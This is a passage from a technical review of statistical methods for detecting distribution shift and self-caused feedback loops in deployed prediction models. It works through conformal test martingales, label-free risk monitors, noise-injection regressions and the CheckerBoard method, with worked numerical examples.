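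The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 30 features needs a p-value below 0.17%, which makes real shifts harder to detect. For monitoring many features, *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring* gives the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The team sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most k × 5%/30, and flags the k features with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features at or below 5%.

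Both corrections assume that the team knows how many tests it will run. A production monitor has no planned end date, so the team needs a method that limits the overall false-alarm rate however many tests it runs. Statisticians call such a method *anytime-valid*.

### Betting against the hypothesis of no change

A *conformal test martingale* is an anytime-valid monitor that works like a gambler betting that the data have changed. It has four steps.

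1. **Score the new case.** The score might be the classifier's uncertainty about it.
2. **Rank the score.** The *conformal p-value* is the share of scores at least as high as the new one, counting the new one itself. If it is the third highest of 100, the p-value is 0.03. When nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the scores.
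3. **Bet.** The gambler stakes money on small p-values, with a payout that is fair if nothing has changed.
4. **Update the wealth.** The gambler starts with 1 and carries all winnings and losses into the next bet. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches a set level.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests multiplying the wealth by (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2), where λ sets the size of the bet. The gambler can base λ on past cases but must fix it before the next score arrives. With λ = 0.8, a p-value of 0 multiplies the wealth by 1.67, a p-value of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 cuts it to a third. In this run, the scores become unusually high from the fourth case on:

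| Case | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.64 | 1.59 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 1.52 | 2.41 |

If every later p-value were 0.05, the wealth would pass 20 after five more cases and 100 after eight.

*Ville's inequality* limits the probability that a lucky streak causes an alarm. When nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 under any rule for stopping by a given time. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100, which happens with probability q. Those runs contribute at least 100q to the expected wealth, so q cannot exceed 1%. An alarm set at 100 times the starting wealth therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the team checks it after every case for years. For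 a 5% limit, the alarm level is 20 times the starting wealth. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often real shifts occur, so a 1% limit doesn't imply that 99% of alarms are correct.

CUSUM charts usually have a weaker guarantee, which covers only the average time until a false alarm. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, note that this allows a false alarm to occur eventually with probability one. In exchange, the worst-case delay in detecting a shift does not depend on how long the system ran normally beforehand. They prove that any monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms has a detection delay that grows at least logarithmically with the time before the shift. A team that can dismiss a false alarm in ten minutes may prefer the CUSUM chart, but the lifetime limit is more useful when an alarm takes a model out of service.

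### Which data to compare against

Monitoring is most likely to miss self-caused shift because of the choice of reference data. A team might compare each week with the one before to avoid alarms from seasonal changes, but then the reference shifts along with the new data. Suppose the share of applicants with a credit card rises half a percentage point a week, from 50% to 60% over 20 weeks, because applicants have learned that the model rewards having one. With 1,000 applicants a week, the weekly index is about 0.0001, far too small to detect. Against a sample of 1,000 from before launch, the index at week 20 is 0.04, with the p-value of 0.000007 calculated above.

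An expanding reference absorbs change too, though more slowly. A standard conformal test martingale adds each new case to the reference, because the p-values would otherwise not be independent. After a shift, the reference therefore takes in shifted cases, which Shaer and colleagues call "test-time contamination". In their demonstration, the data changed at step 300, and the p-values moved sharply away from their normal average of 0.5, then drifted back towards it as the reference filled with shifted cases. If the reference holds 1,000 cases when the data changes, half of it will be shifted data after another 1,000.

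Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, ran 50 such martingales on simulated data with a harmful label shift. When the shift was present from the first case, the wealth did not grow, because all the cases the monitor received came from the same distribution. When the shift came somewhat later, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it, even though it lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Similarly, if a model changes its users' behaviour on the first day, a monitor that starts collecting its reference data that day would miss the change.

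The reference data should include an untouched sample that the team set aside before launch. Training data make a poor reference because a model is usually more confident about cases it has trained on, so new data would look different even if nothing had changed. The team should not replace the sample whenever it retrains the model, because the new reference would already contain the accumulated effect of the feedback loop.

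Ordinary drift also accumulates against a fixed reference, so a monitor that compares a crash model's current data with a summer sample will raise an alarm every winter. One solution is to run two monitors, one comparing current data with the pre-launch sample to detect accumulated change and the other comparing it with recent data to detect sudden change. The team must divide the permitted false-alarm rate between them. If only the pre-launch comparison raises an alarm, the shift was probably gradual.

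### Martingales with a fixed reference

Freezing the reference sample in a conformal test martingale can cause false alarms. If the sample happens to contain slightly too many low scores, new cases will rank slightly too high. The test's betting strategy exploits this pattern, so the martingale grows even though nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues found that this pushed the false-alarm rate well above its 5% target, especially with small reference samples.

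Their remedy is in effect a tax on bets. With n reference scores, the estimated cumulative distribution lies within

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ. The monitor charges each bet in proportion to ε, so the gambler profits only if the p-values differ from 0.5 by more than ε on average. For δ = 0.1, ε is 0.12 with 100 reference cases and 0.039 with 1,000. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this means the monitor can't reliably detect a rise of less than about 0.44 standard deviations with 100 cases, or 0.14 with 1,000. A slow feedback loop must push the data at least that far before the wealth starts to grow.

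Shaer and colleagues prove that the monitor will eventually detect any fixed shift large enough to overcome the tax. They tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. It detected shifts faster than the standard martingale with about 500 or more reference images, but with 100 the tax made it too conservative. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the reference sample is not an unlucky one, so the overall bound is higher than the alarm level. With a 5% alarm level and δ = 0.1, Liu and colleagues' overall bound comes to 14.5%, although the observed rate stayed below 5% in their tests.

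The monitor also reacts slowly after a long quiet period, because the gambler loses money while there is no shift to detect and must first win it back. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, its median delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation was 24 cases if the shift came at the start and 216 if it came after 4,000 normal cases. Their version divides the starting wealth among many gamblers who begin betting at different times, so one who begins just after the shift has no losses to win back. On ImageNet-C, with 1,000 reference images and a shift after 8,000 normal ones, this version took 51 images to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for the earlier method. The theory assumes a single jump to a new, stable distribution, but feedback often keeps changing the data, and only experiments support using the method for gradual change.

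Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by working out the dependence exactly. The n reference scores divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 slots. If nothing has changed, and Nⱼ of the t − 1 cases so far have landed in slot j, the next one lands there with probability

(1 + Nⱼ)/(n + t).

These are the probabilities of an urn that gains a ball of the drawn colour after each draw, much like the policing urn. With nine reference scores, the top slot starts at 10%. If three of the first five cases land there, it rises to 4/15, or about 27%. Another high score is then weaker evidence of a shift than it would have been at the start, and the bets are adjusted for this.

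In nine simulated settings with 1,000 reference cases, this method needed 10% to 23% fewer cases than Shaer and colleagues' method to reach an 80% chance of detection. The gain was much larger with small reference samples. On corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C, with 20 reference images, it needed 28 new images to reach 80%, while the earlier method had not reached 80% after 5,000.

Kuang and Xia also point out that a gambler who bets that scores have risen or fallen gains nothing if they spread out equally in both directions. When the standard deviation of simulated scores grew by half and the mean stayed the same, the standard martingale and the method of Shaer and colleagues almost never detected the change within 1,000 cases. Betting on the distance from the median detected it almost every time. A recommender that drives its users towards opposite extremes could cause this kind of shift,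 so a team should divide the starting wealth between both bets.

No amount of monitoring can fully make up for a small reference sample. Kuang and Xia prove this for normally distributed scores that shift by μ standard deviations. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate for every possible distribution detects the shift with probability at most Φ(μ√n − 1.645), where n is the number of reference cases and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the limit is 26% with 100 reference cases and 94% with 1,000, even if the monitor runs forever. The team should consider this limit when choosing the size of its pre-launch sample.

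### Monitoring error with few or no labels

A shift in the inputs may be harmless, so it is better to monitor the error rate itself where possible. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that bets directly on the model's losses. After each case, the monitor multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε), where ε is the error rate the team tolerates and z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With ε = 10% and λ = 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. Ten cases therefore multiply the wealth by 0.38 if one is an error and by 4.6 if three are.

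The method does not assume that cases are independent, which helps when earlier outputs affect later cases. In tests on images and ship-engine data, it kept false alarms within the limit, whereas tracking the average error since launch produced too many. But the method needs the label of every case it uses.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method that needs only a few real labels. A second model labels the remaining cases, and the real labels are used to correct its bias. Suppose that, measured against the second model's labels, the deployed model's error rate is 12% on the cases without real labels and 15% on the cases with them. Measured against the real labels, the rate on the latter cases is 20%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (20% − 15%) = 17%. The monitor raises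 an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error since launch exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues compared this monitor with one that used only the labelled cases. Each step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, and they allowed a false-alarm rate of 25%.

| Task | Error crosses the limit | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with labelled cases only |
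|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The unlabelled cases thus shortened the delay by 20% and 12%. In the question-answering task, the alarm came earlier with a better second model, at step 450 on average with labels from GPT-4.1 and step 509 with labels from a small open model. The correction works because the labelled cases are a random sample of all cases. A lender that has labels only for approved applicants lacks such a sample, so its estimate could be wrong for everyone it refused.

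Some monitors use no new labels at all. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the true errors with estimated ones. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the model's own uncertainty to obtain a lower bound on its error. For simple right-or-wrong errors, the idea is roughly

error rate now ≥ share of uncertain cases now − share of launch cases that were uncertain but correct.

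If 9% of launch cases were uncertain but correct, and the model is now uncertain about 40% of cases, at least 31% of its predictions should be wrong. This assumes that the share of uncertain but correct cases has risen by no more than the current share of confident errors. The monitor gives false alarms if inputs become harder to classify with confidence but the predictions stay correct. It also raises no alarm if the model becomes confidently wrong, which could well happen when a model retrains on its own outputs, because its new labels match its old predictions.

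Schirmer and colleagues designed the monitor for models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs. It raised an alarm within 25 steps on severely corrupted images and raised none on satellite photographs, where the error rose but stayed within the limit. It also detected a model that had adjusted itself to put every image in the same class. However, the monitor's assumption failed throughout the test of a fixed model on severely corrupted images. The monitor also never raised an alarm in Zhang and colleagues' noisy-image experiment, which used a fixed model too. Checking the assumption requires labels, so even a team using a label-free monitor should occasionally label a small random sample.

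### An alarm does not identify the cause

All these methods test whether the data or the error rate still match a reference, so none of them can distinguish a shift caused by the model's own predictions from one that would have happened anyway. Some newer methods narrow the possible causes by identifying the type of shift. *WATCH* (2025), for example, uses weighted martingales to separate concept shift from extreme covariate shift, but either type can have an outside cause. A stricter false-alarm limit would not help, because an alarm about ordinary drift counts as a correct detection.

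## Measuring feedback by adding random noise to predictions

To find out whether a model is causing a shift, a team has to vary the model's output and see how the data change. One of the least disruptive ways is to add a small random number to each prediction before anyone uses it. If the next predictions are higher for cases that received a positive number than for cases that received a negative one, the output must be affecting the data, because the numbers are otherwise unrelated to the cases.

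Wager and colleagues developed this method for a practical problem at Google. The search-ads team had a classifier that scored pairs of queries and ads for "shoppiness", and other teams wanted to use the scores. In a reply to reviewers, they explain that this classifier could fall into the same loop as the "newsy" one. It uses click-through rate as a feature, so if an engineer on another team adds seller ratings to high-scoring ads and the ratings attract clicks, the scores will rise further. Human raters label pairs only before the launch, so the team can't check afterwards whether the classifier is still right. Worry about this loop had already delayed some collaborations.

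### Why ordinary logs are not enough

Correlation in ordinary logs can't reveal feedback, because an ad that scores highly this week will usually score highly next week anyway.

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves a simple version of this for data from before a model's launch. Suppose the next outcome equals a part that depends on history, plus β times an algorithm's action, plus random error. If the algorithm has never acted, every value of β produces the same records, but each implies a different error after launch.

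Records from after the launch have a similar problem if the model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs. Suppose a borrower's outcome is 2x + 0.5ŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ is the lender's prediction, and the lender always predicts ŷ = 2x. The outcome is then 3x, just as it would be if the feature alone produced 3x. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that the effect of the prediction cannot in general be determined from such data, because the data lack overlap, meaning that borrowers with the same features always receive the same prediction.

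Adding noise supplies the missing variation by giving different predictions to borrowers with the same x. If one of two such borrowers receives a prediction 0.1 higher, the first formula implies that their outcomes will differ by 0.05 on average, and the second implies no average difference.

### The regression

Let s be the score the model computes today and s′ its next score for the same case. The team draws a random number ν for each case, publishes s + ν instead of s, and waits for the next score. Wager and colleagues assume that feedback is additive:

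s′ = (the next score had the model never published anything) + f(s + ν).

In the simplest case, f is a straight line with slope β, so a slope of 0.1 means that a tenth of any increase in today's published score returns in the next one. The noise then adds βν to the next score, and the team can estimate β by regressing s′ on ν:

estimate of β = Cov(s′, ν) / Var(ν).

For example, suppose the team adds 0.2 to half the scores, chosen at random, and subtracts 0.2 from the rest. If the next scores average 0.04 higher in the raised half, the estimated slope is 0.04/0.4 = 0.1. Seasonal trends, competitors' sales and changes in the public's interests affect both halves alike, so they cannot explain the difference.

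The noise works only if people and other software use the noisy score. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) therefore describes injecting it "secretly", so that other engineering teams never see the raw score. If a team used the raw score instead, the noise would not affect its decisions, and the regression would miss any feedback those decisions cause.

### How many cases it takes

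Next scores differ between cases for many reasons other than the noise, which makes the estimate imprecise. The first theorem of Wager and colleagues gives its approximate variance for n independent cases:

Var(estimate of β) ≈ σ² / (n σ_ν²),

where σ² is the variance the next scores would have without added noise, and σ_ν² is the variance of the noise. With σ = 0.2, σ_ν = 0.02 and 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.2/(0.02 × 100) = 0.1. A slope of 0.1 would be no larger than its own standard error, so the team would probably miss it.

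An 80% chance of detecting that slope in a test at the 5% level requires about 78,000 cases, because the slope must be 2.8 times its standard error. Doubling the noise would reduce the required number of cases to a quarter, as would looking for a slope twice as large.

The team can also reduce the natural variance. Much of it comes from lasting differences between cases, which today's score already reflects. The team first estimates μ(s), the average next score of cases whose score today is s, and then regresses the remainder, s′ − μ(s), on the noise. The second theorem shows that the formula still holds if σ² is replaced by the variance that today's score leaves unexplained. The next table assumes σ = 0.2 and a team that wants to detect a slope of 0.1 with the same test.

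| Standard deviation of noise | Cases needed without the adjustment | Cases needed if today's score explains 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 314,000 | 31,000 |
| 0.02 | 78,000 | 7,800 |
| 0.05 | 12,600 | 1,300 |
| 0.10 | 3,100 | 310 |

The adjustment must use the raw score. The published score contains the noise, so removing everything that score explains would also remove part of the feedback. The noise therefore needs its own field in the log.

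### Curves and jumps

Feedback is rarely a straight line. An engineer may add seller ratings only to ads whose score exceeds a threshold, in which case f jumps at that point. To fit a curve or a jump, Wager and colleagues use the relation

s′ − μ(s) = f(s + ν) − f̄(s) + error,

where f̄(s) is the average of f(s + ν) over all the noise the team might have drawn. The average next score μ(s) already includes the ordinary trend and the average feedback at s. What remains is the extra feedback that this particular draw of noise caused.

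Suppose an ad with a raw score of −0.1 gets seller ratings if its published score is above zero, and the ratings raise its next score by 0.3. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, about 34% of such ads cross the threshold, and their next scores average 0.3 higher than those of the rest. Ads with a raw score of −2 almost never cross, so they provide almost no information about this effect.

In practice, Wager and colleagues build f from splines, which are smooth curves joined at chosen points, and add a jump where they expect one. They can then fit f with ordinary linear regression. One reviewer called the techniques neither novel nor interesting, but Wager and colleagues replied that the techniques had to be simple because the managers would not have trusted an untested algorithm on live servers.

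The method can't determine the constant part of f. If launching the model raised every later score by 0.5, regardless of the published score, the noise would be uncorrelated with that rise, so the method couldn't detect it. Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero, a choice they call rather arbitrary. The fitted curve therefore shows how feedback changes with the published score, but not how far the whole system has moved since launch.

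The first test of the method used six simulated feedback functions, including one with no feedback. Each simulation had 100,000 cases, and the standard deviation was 0.5 for the natural noise and 0.25 for the added noise. The estimates were accurate in all six, though less so at high scores, where there were few cases.

### The search-engine pilot

Wager and colleagues used historical data from a real classifier and added artificial feedback to it. Neither the feedback nor the noise involved any users. The paper's abstract could suggest a live experiment, because it says that the method was applied to a model in use at an internet company.

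The data had about 100,000 rows. Half was used to fit the classifier and half to simulate feedback over five periods. About six rules created the feedback. Roughly, each rule increased a certain feature by a random amount in the next period if that feature was high and the published score was above even odds. The noise added to predictions had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, enough to move a prediction of 50% to about 52.5%.

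These rules break the additive assumption, because the feedback depends on a feature as well as on the published score. Wager and colleagues intended this as a hard test. Since they had created the feedback, they could compute the scores without it and compare their estimate with the best additive approximation. The estimate had roughly the right shape. The usual error bars were too narrow, so they calculated new ones by repeatedly resampling the data. The average feedback was well within the classifier's noise level, and they thought it might not be a serious concern yet.

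This is useful evidence that the regression can cope with one realistic violation of its assumptions. The amount of feedback found depends on the rules the researchers wrote, so it doesn't measure feedback in a search engine. It also can't show how other teams would react to noisy scores. A reviewer complained that the paper did not report the natural noise in the pilot, so readers could not tell whether the added noise was large or small. Wager and colleagues replied that the company would not allow more detail, because spammers who understood the classifier could make a lot of money from it.

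### What the noise can miss

The regression detects effects on later scores, not on outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that we cannot learn how a prediction changes its outcome from a sequence of predictions alone. In the coin example, the marks never change, so the model's next score stays the same and the estimated slope is zero. The team should therefore also regress the outcomes, as they arrive, on the noise. For the coin with ε = 0.2, noise of 0.02 and a 74% chance of heads, the team would need about 94,000 tosses for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

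Chamandy and colleagues state the assumption that feedback depends only on the latest published score. One reviewer of the original paper objected that a prediction could act directly on data several periods later. Wager and colleagues replied that the regression needs only the earlier score, its noise and a later score, whatever the time between them. A team that knows roughly how long the feedback loop takes can therefore choose a longer interval between the two scores.

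A longer interval is not enough if people respond only to repeated exposure. If the team redraws the noise every week for 25 weeks, the standard deviation of a user's average noise is a fifth of the weekly value, so detecting a response to that average would take 25 times as many cases, about two million instead of 78,000. Keeping the same noise for each user throughout would be better, although the same people would then receive the altered scores for months.

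In the additive model, feedback depends only on the published score, so opposite effects in two groups can cancel out. Wager and colleagues suggest letting the feedback function vary with other features, such as region.

**Competition between cases.** If two ads compete for one position, noise that raises one ad's score may take clicks from the other. The regression would then find feedback even if raising both scores together had no effect. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) describes a similar problem on a platform that pays suppliers. Doubling the payments to a random half of them would draw more of that half into the market and leave less demand for the rest, so comparing the two halves would misstate the effect of raising payments to all suppliers. To solve this, the paper models the few quantities through which suppliers affect each other, such as total supply.

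Small noise can reveal a threshold if enough cases have scores close to it, but it can't reveal a reaction that occurs only after a large change, such as customers complaining only when their score moves by 0.2. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that noise within fixed limits identifies the effects only of predictions within those limits. Laplace noise, which some systems add to protect privacy, has no limits, so in theory it identifies the effect of any prediction. In practice, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 exceeds 0.2 less than once in a million draws.

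Extrapolating from small changes can also misestimate the size of an effect. Schmitt notes that the effect of a trade on a market price grows roughly with the square root of the trade's size. Suppose a trade of one unit moves the price by 1. Small variations around one unit would give a slope of 0.5, which implies that a trade of four units would move the price by 2.5, whereas the square-root rule gives 2.

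### What the noise costs

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 adds only 0.0004 to the expected squared error of the published scores, but it can still reverse decisions. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the system acts on every score above one half, this noise reverses about 1.6% of decisions. These are all borderline cases, where the score provides little reason to prefer one decision to the other. If the harm depends mainly on the largest change, Wager and colleagues suggest adding or subtracting a fixed amount instead of drawing the noise from a normal distribution.

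*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes a live experiment on Microsoft's Bing search engine that gives some idea of the cost of adding noise in advertising. The engine multiplied the minimum score that an ad needed for a prominent position by a random number, which was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The experiment covered 22 million result pages over five weeks. Pages with randomisation had slightly more prominent ads than pages without it, but the differences in clicks and revenue were not statistically significant. Estimates from the experiment also accurately predicted the results of a separate test in which the minimum scores were 18% lower.

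Bing's experiment used much larger random changes than the noise in the pilot, which suggests that a search engine can tolerate them. The experiment did not measure slow feedback, because Bing assigned each page view separately, regardless of the user, to exclude users' and advertisers' later reactions. Bing also could not randomise the bids, because advertisers expect to pay prices based on the bids they entered. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* therefore proposes applying the random multiplier to the estimated click probability.

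Once a team has estimated the feedback, it can try to subtract it from later scores. Wager and colleagues compare the expected squared error with and without this correction, for linear feedback:

- without the correction, β² × E[s²];
- with the correction, Var(estimate of β) × E[s²] + σ_ν².

With 10,000 cases, σ = 0.2, an average squared score of 1 and a true slope of 0.1, ignoring the feedback adds 0.01 to the mean squared error. Correcting for it with noise of 0.02 adds slightly more, 0.0104. The best noise level by this formula is about 0.045, which adds 0.004. Even at that level, correcting reduces the error only if the slope exceeds about 0.063. A team with less feedback than this would do better to find the engineer causing it, or to leave it alone.

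Chamandy and colleagues simulated the correction over 52 weeks, with 100,000 cases, a slope of 0.3 and natural noise of 1. With added noise of 0.1, the first corrected scores were about as bad as uncorrected ones, but they improved quickly, if unevenly. Added noise of 0.7 worked well, while 1.3 made the early scores poor and added little stability later. In this simulation, the best of the three levels was close to the natural noise, but Wager and colleagues say that detecting feedback generally requires less added noise.

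The objection is more serious when a score affects someone's loan or medical treatment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that random predictions in lending would mean random interest rates, which regulation currently prevents. Small noise would affect fewer people, but an applicant near the threshold could still lose a loan because of a random draw, and keeping the noise secret makes this harder to defend. A hospital would probably have to treat such noise as a clinical trial, with review and consent. Alternatively, if a system already adds noise for privacy, the team can record each draw and run the regression without disturbing anyone further, as long as it protects those records as carefully as the raw scores.

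### Later uses

There appears to be no published account of the full method running on a live system, although companies may use it without saying so. Chamandy and colleagues' follow-up is a simulation. Schmitt proves that randomised actions can identify linear feedback and gives an error bound for a finite sample, but does not test the result on a deployed system.

The most similar recent method uses completely random predictions instead of adding small noise. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, then tests whether the two groups have different outcomes. Teams can do this while they collect training data, before they have a model to deploy. If the outcome occurs in 50% of one group and 60% of the other, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 190 cases per group. At that size, the expected test statistic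 just reaches the 5% threshold, so the test would detect the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 390 cases per group. If the effect were linear, detecting it with noise of 0.02 would take nearly half a million cases.

Gower-Winter and Krempl found no dataset designed to study how predictions change outcomes, so they tested their method on records from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. In the full data, position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was tiny and clicks were rare, so the method detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000 from the men's data. An item's position is also a poor substitute for a prediction about a person. Where making enough random predictions would be too costly or unethical, Gower-Winter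 and Krempl suggest that deploying a model at all may be inappropriate unless the team can detect feedback without intervening, which they add usually requires even more data.

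## Measuring feedback by alternating imposed predictions

Adding noise to each prediction separately can miss effects on other people. Suppose a lender approves an applicant who has two credit lines, and the applicant's friends hear about it, open a second credit line and apply too. The friends are new cases with their own noise, so the regression would not connect them to the first applicant's score. A team can detect this kind of loop by imposing the same prediction on every case of a certain kind for a while, then reversing it, and checking whether the mix of incoming cases changes in response.

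Gower-Winter and colleagues published a method of this kind, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, at the AAAI conference in 2025. It has three steps.

1. **Impose labels.** The team splits one feature into regions and gives every case in a region the same label, whatever the model would have predicted. After a trial of τ cases, it swaps the labels. On a plot of the feature against time, the labels form a checkerboard.
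2. **Measure the change within each trial.** Among the cases that received a given label, the team compares the share for which it was correct at the start of the trial with the share at the end. If a correct label attracts more cases of the same kind, this share rises.
3. **Test the changes.** A Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, checks whether the changes lean in one direction over many trials.

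The second step needs the true labels, so a lender would have to wait for repayments before it could run the test.

### An example by hand

Suppose a news site predicts whether each visitor wants sport or politics, and visitors who get what they wanted return more often and bring similar people. In the first trial, the team shows sport to every younger visitor and politics to every older one. In the next, it swaps the two. The team examines the first and last 100 of the 1,000 visitors in each trial, about half of whom are younger.

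| Trial | Group shown sport | Wanted sport, start of trial | Wanted sport, end of trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Younger | 25 of 50 | 30 of 50 | +10 points |
| 2 | Older | 20 of 50 | 25 of 50 | +10 points |
| 3 | Younger | 25 of 50 | 31 of 50 | +12 points |
| 4 | Older | 20 of 50 | 24 of 50 | +8 points |

Older visitors start the second trial at 40% because the first trial showed them politics, which attracted politics readers. The share who want sport rises in whichever group is shown it.

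The test compares these four changes with the changes in the share of wrong predictions, which are −10, −10, −12 and −8. Every number in the first list exceeds every number in the second, which gives a p-value of 0.029. A fifth trial with the same pattern would lower the p-value to 0.008, below the test level of 0.01.

The team repeats the procedure for the politics label and should check whether the share who want politics moves in the same direction as the share who want sport. Even without feedback, a football tournament could raise the sport share in every trial, but it would lower the politics share. If both labels create feedback loops, both shares rise.

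The paper's pseudocode has an error in the first step, so anyone implementing the method should follow the paper's description of that step instead. The pseudocode finds the current trial by dividing the feature value by τ, so the labels would never swap. It should divide the case's position in the sequence by τ.

### Results on simulated data

Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no dataset with documented self-caused shift, so they built a simulator. It groups cases into many small clusters. Each cluster has a true label and a weight, and the simulator draws new cases from the clusters in proportion to their weights. When a case receives the label that feeds the loop, its cluster's weight rises by σ in a self-fulfilling loop or falls by σ in a self-defeating one. The main experiments had one feature, two classes and 100 clusters per class, so the starting weights added up to about 100. At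 σ = 0.001, a trial of 1,000 cases would add only about 0.5 to that total.

Each run had 100,000 cases, and the researchers did 50 runs per setting with a test level of 0.01. Trials lasted 1,000 cases unless stated otherwise. Two of the experiments gave these detection rates:

| Strength of the loop (σ) | Self-defeating loops in both classes | Loop in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10% | 10% |
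| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

At σ = 0.0001, the method raised an alarm no more often than when there was no feedback at all.

Longer trials helped at every loop strength, because the loop had more time to develop before the labels swapped. The method was unlikely to detect a weak loop with short trials. But for a fixed number of cases, longer trials mean fewer trials. For example, 100,000 cases make 100 trials of 1,000 or ten trials of 10,000. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, make the same point about a ride-hailing company that alternates between two fares for the whole city. If the company divides 20,000 ride requests into 20 blocks, it has only 20 independent assignments.

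A loop can attract cases that differ somewhat from the original ones. If the regions are narrow, some of these cases fall into a neighbouring region and get the opposite label, which weakens the loop. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore recommend making the regions as wide as possible.

### Why there are too many false alarms

Across all their experiments, Gower-Winter and colleagues found false detections in 0% to 20% of runs without feedback. They call these rates low, but the highest is 20 times the nominal 1%. The rates are imprecise because each setting had only 50 runs, and five false alarms in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%. Even so, chance probably doesn't explain the excess over 1%.

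The likely cause is that the Mann–Whitney test assumes its two lists are independent, but here one list is the other with the signs reversed. With five trials and no feedback, the five changes all have the same sign one time in 16 (6.25%), and the test then gives a p-value of 0.008. With many trials, a nominal 1% test raises a false alarm about 7% of the time for each class, or about 13% if an alarm from either class counts.

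A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the single list of changes avoids counting the same evidence twice. It needs at least eight trials to reach the 1% level, since eight changes all have the same sign by chance one time in 128.

A better fix is to toss a coin before each trial to decide which region gets which label. If the imposed labels have no effect on later cases, the same visitors would have arrived whatever the coin showed. The team can therefore recalculate the result for other possible sequences of tosses and see how unusual the actual result is. This keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level without assuming anything about trends in the data.

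### Saturation

A team would normally want its model to handle most cases during the test. Gower-Winter and colleagues tried this by sending each case at random either to the checkerboard or to a classifier. When the classifier only guessed, it could take up to 75% of cases before detection suffered much. A classifier that predicted class 1 for every positive feature value and class 0 for the rest was a much bigger problem:

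| Share of cases sent to this classifier | Detection rate, two regions | Detection rate, four regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |
| 99% | 2% | 0% |

The classifier also creates a feedback loop. It keeps reinforcing class 1 on the positive side and class 0 on the negative side until almost every case on each side belongs to the expected class, and those shares can hardly rise further. When the checkerboard imposes the opposite label, few cases belong to that class, and their clusters have little weight. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this *saturation* and compare it to a performatively stable state, like the coin that has settled at 75% heads.

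If a system has run for years, a test that finds no feedback is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The team should test early. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with the checkerboard alone and gradually handing cases to the model.

Alternatively, the team can disturb the stable state by using a checkerboard with four regions instead of two. Half of each side then always gets the "wrong" label, which slows saturation. This raised detection from 58% to 100% when the classifier handled a quarter of the cases, but it hardly helped when the classifier handled half.

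### Ordinary drift, cycles and carry-over

To simulate sudden ordinary drift, Gower-Winter and colleagues moved every cluster to a random new position up to 400 times per run. Without feedback, this caused few false alarms. With feedback, detection declined slowly, then fell sharply once the moves came more often than the swaps. Gradual drift, in which the clusters moved steadily and sometimes changed direction, had almost no effect. The researchers call this result "perhaps overly optimistic", because a cluster that moves from one region to another during a trial could create a false alarm or hide a real loop. The simulated drift also moved cases along the feature without changing how common each class was, so it did not test a case like the football tournament.

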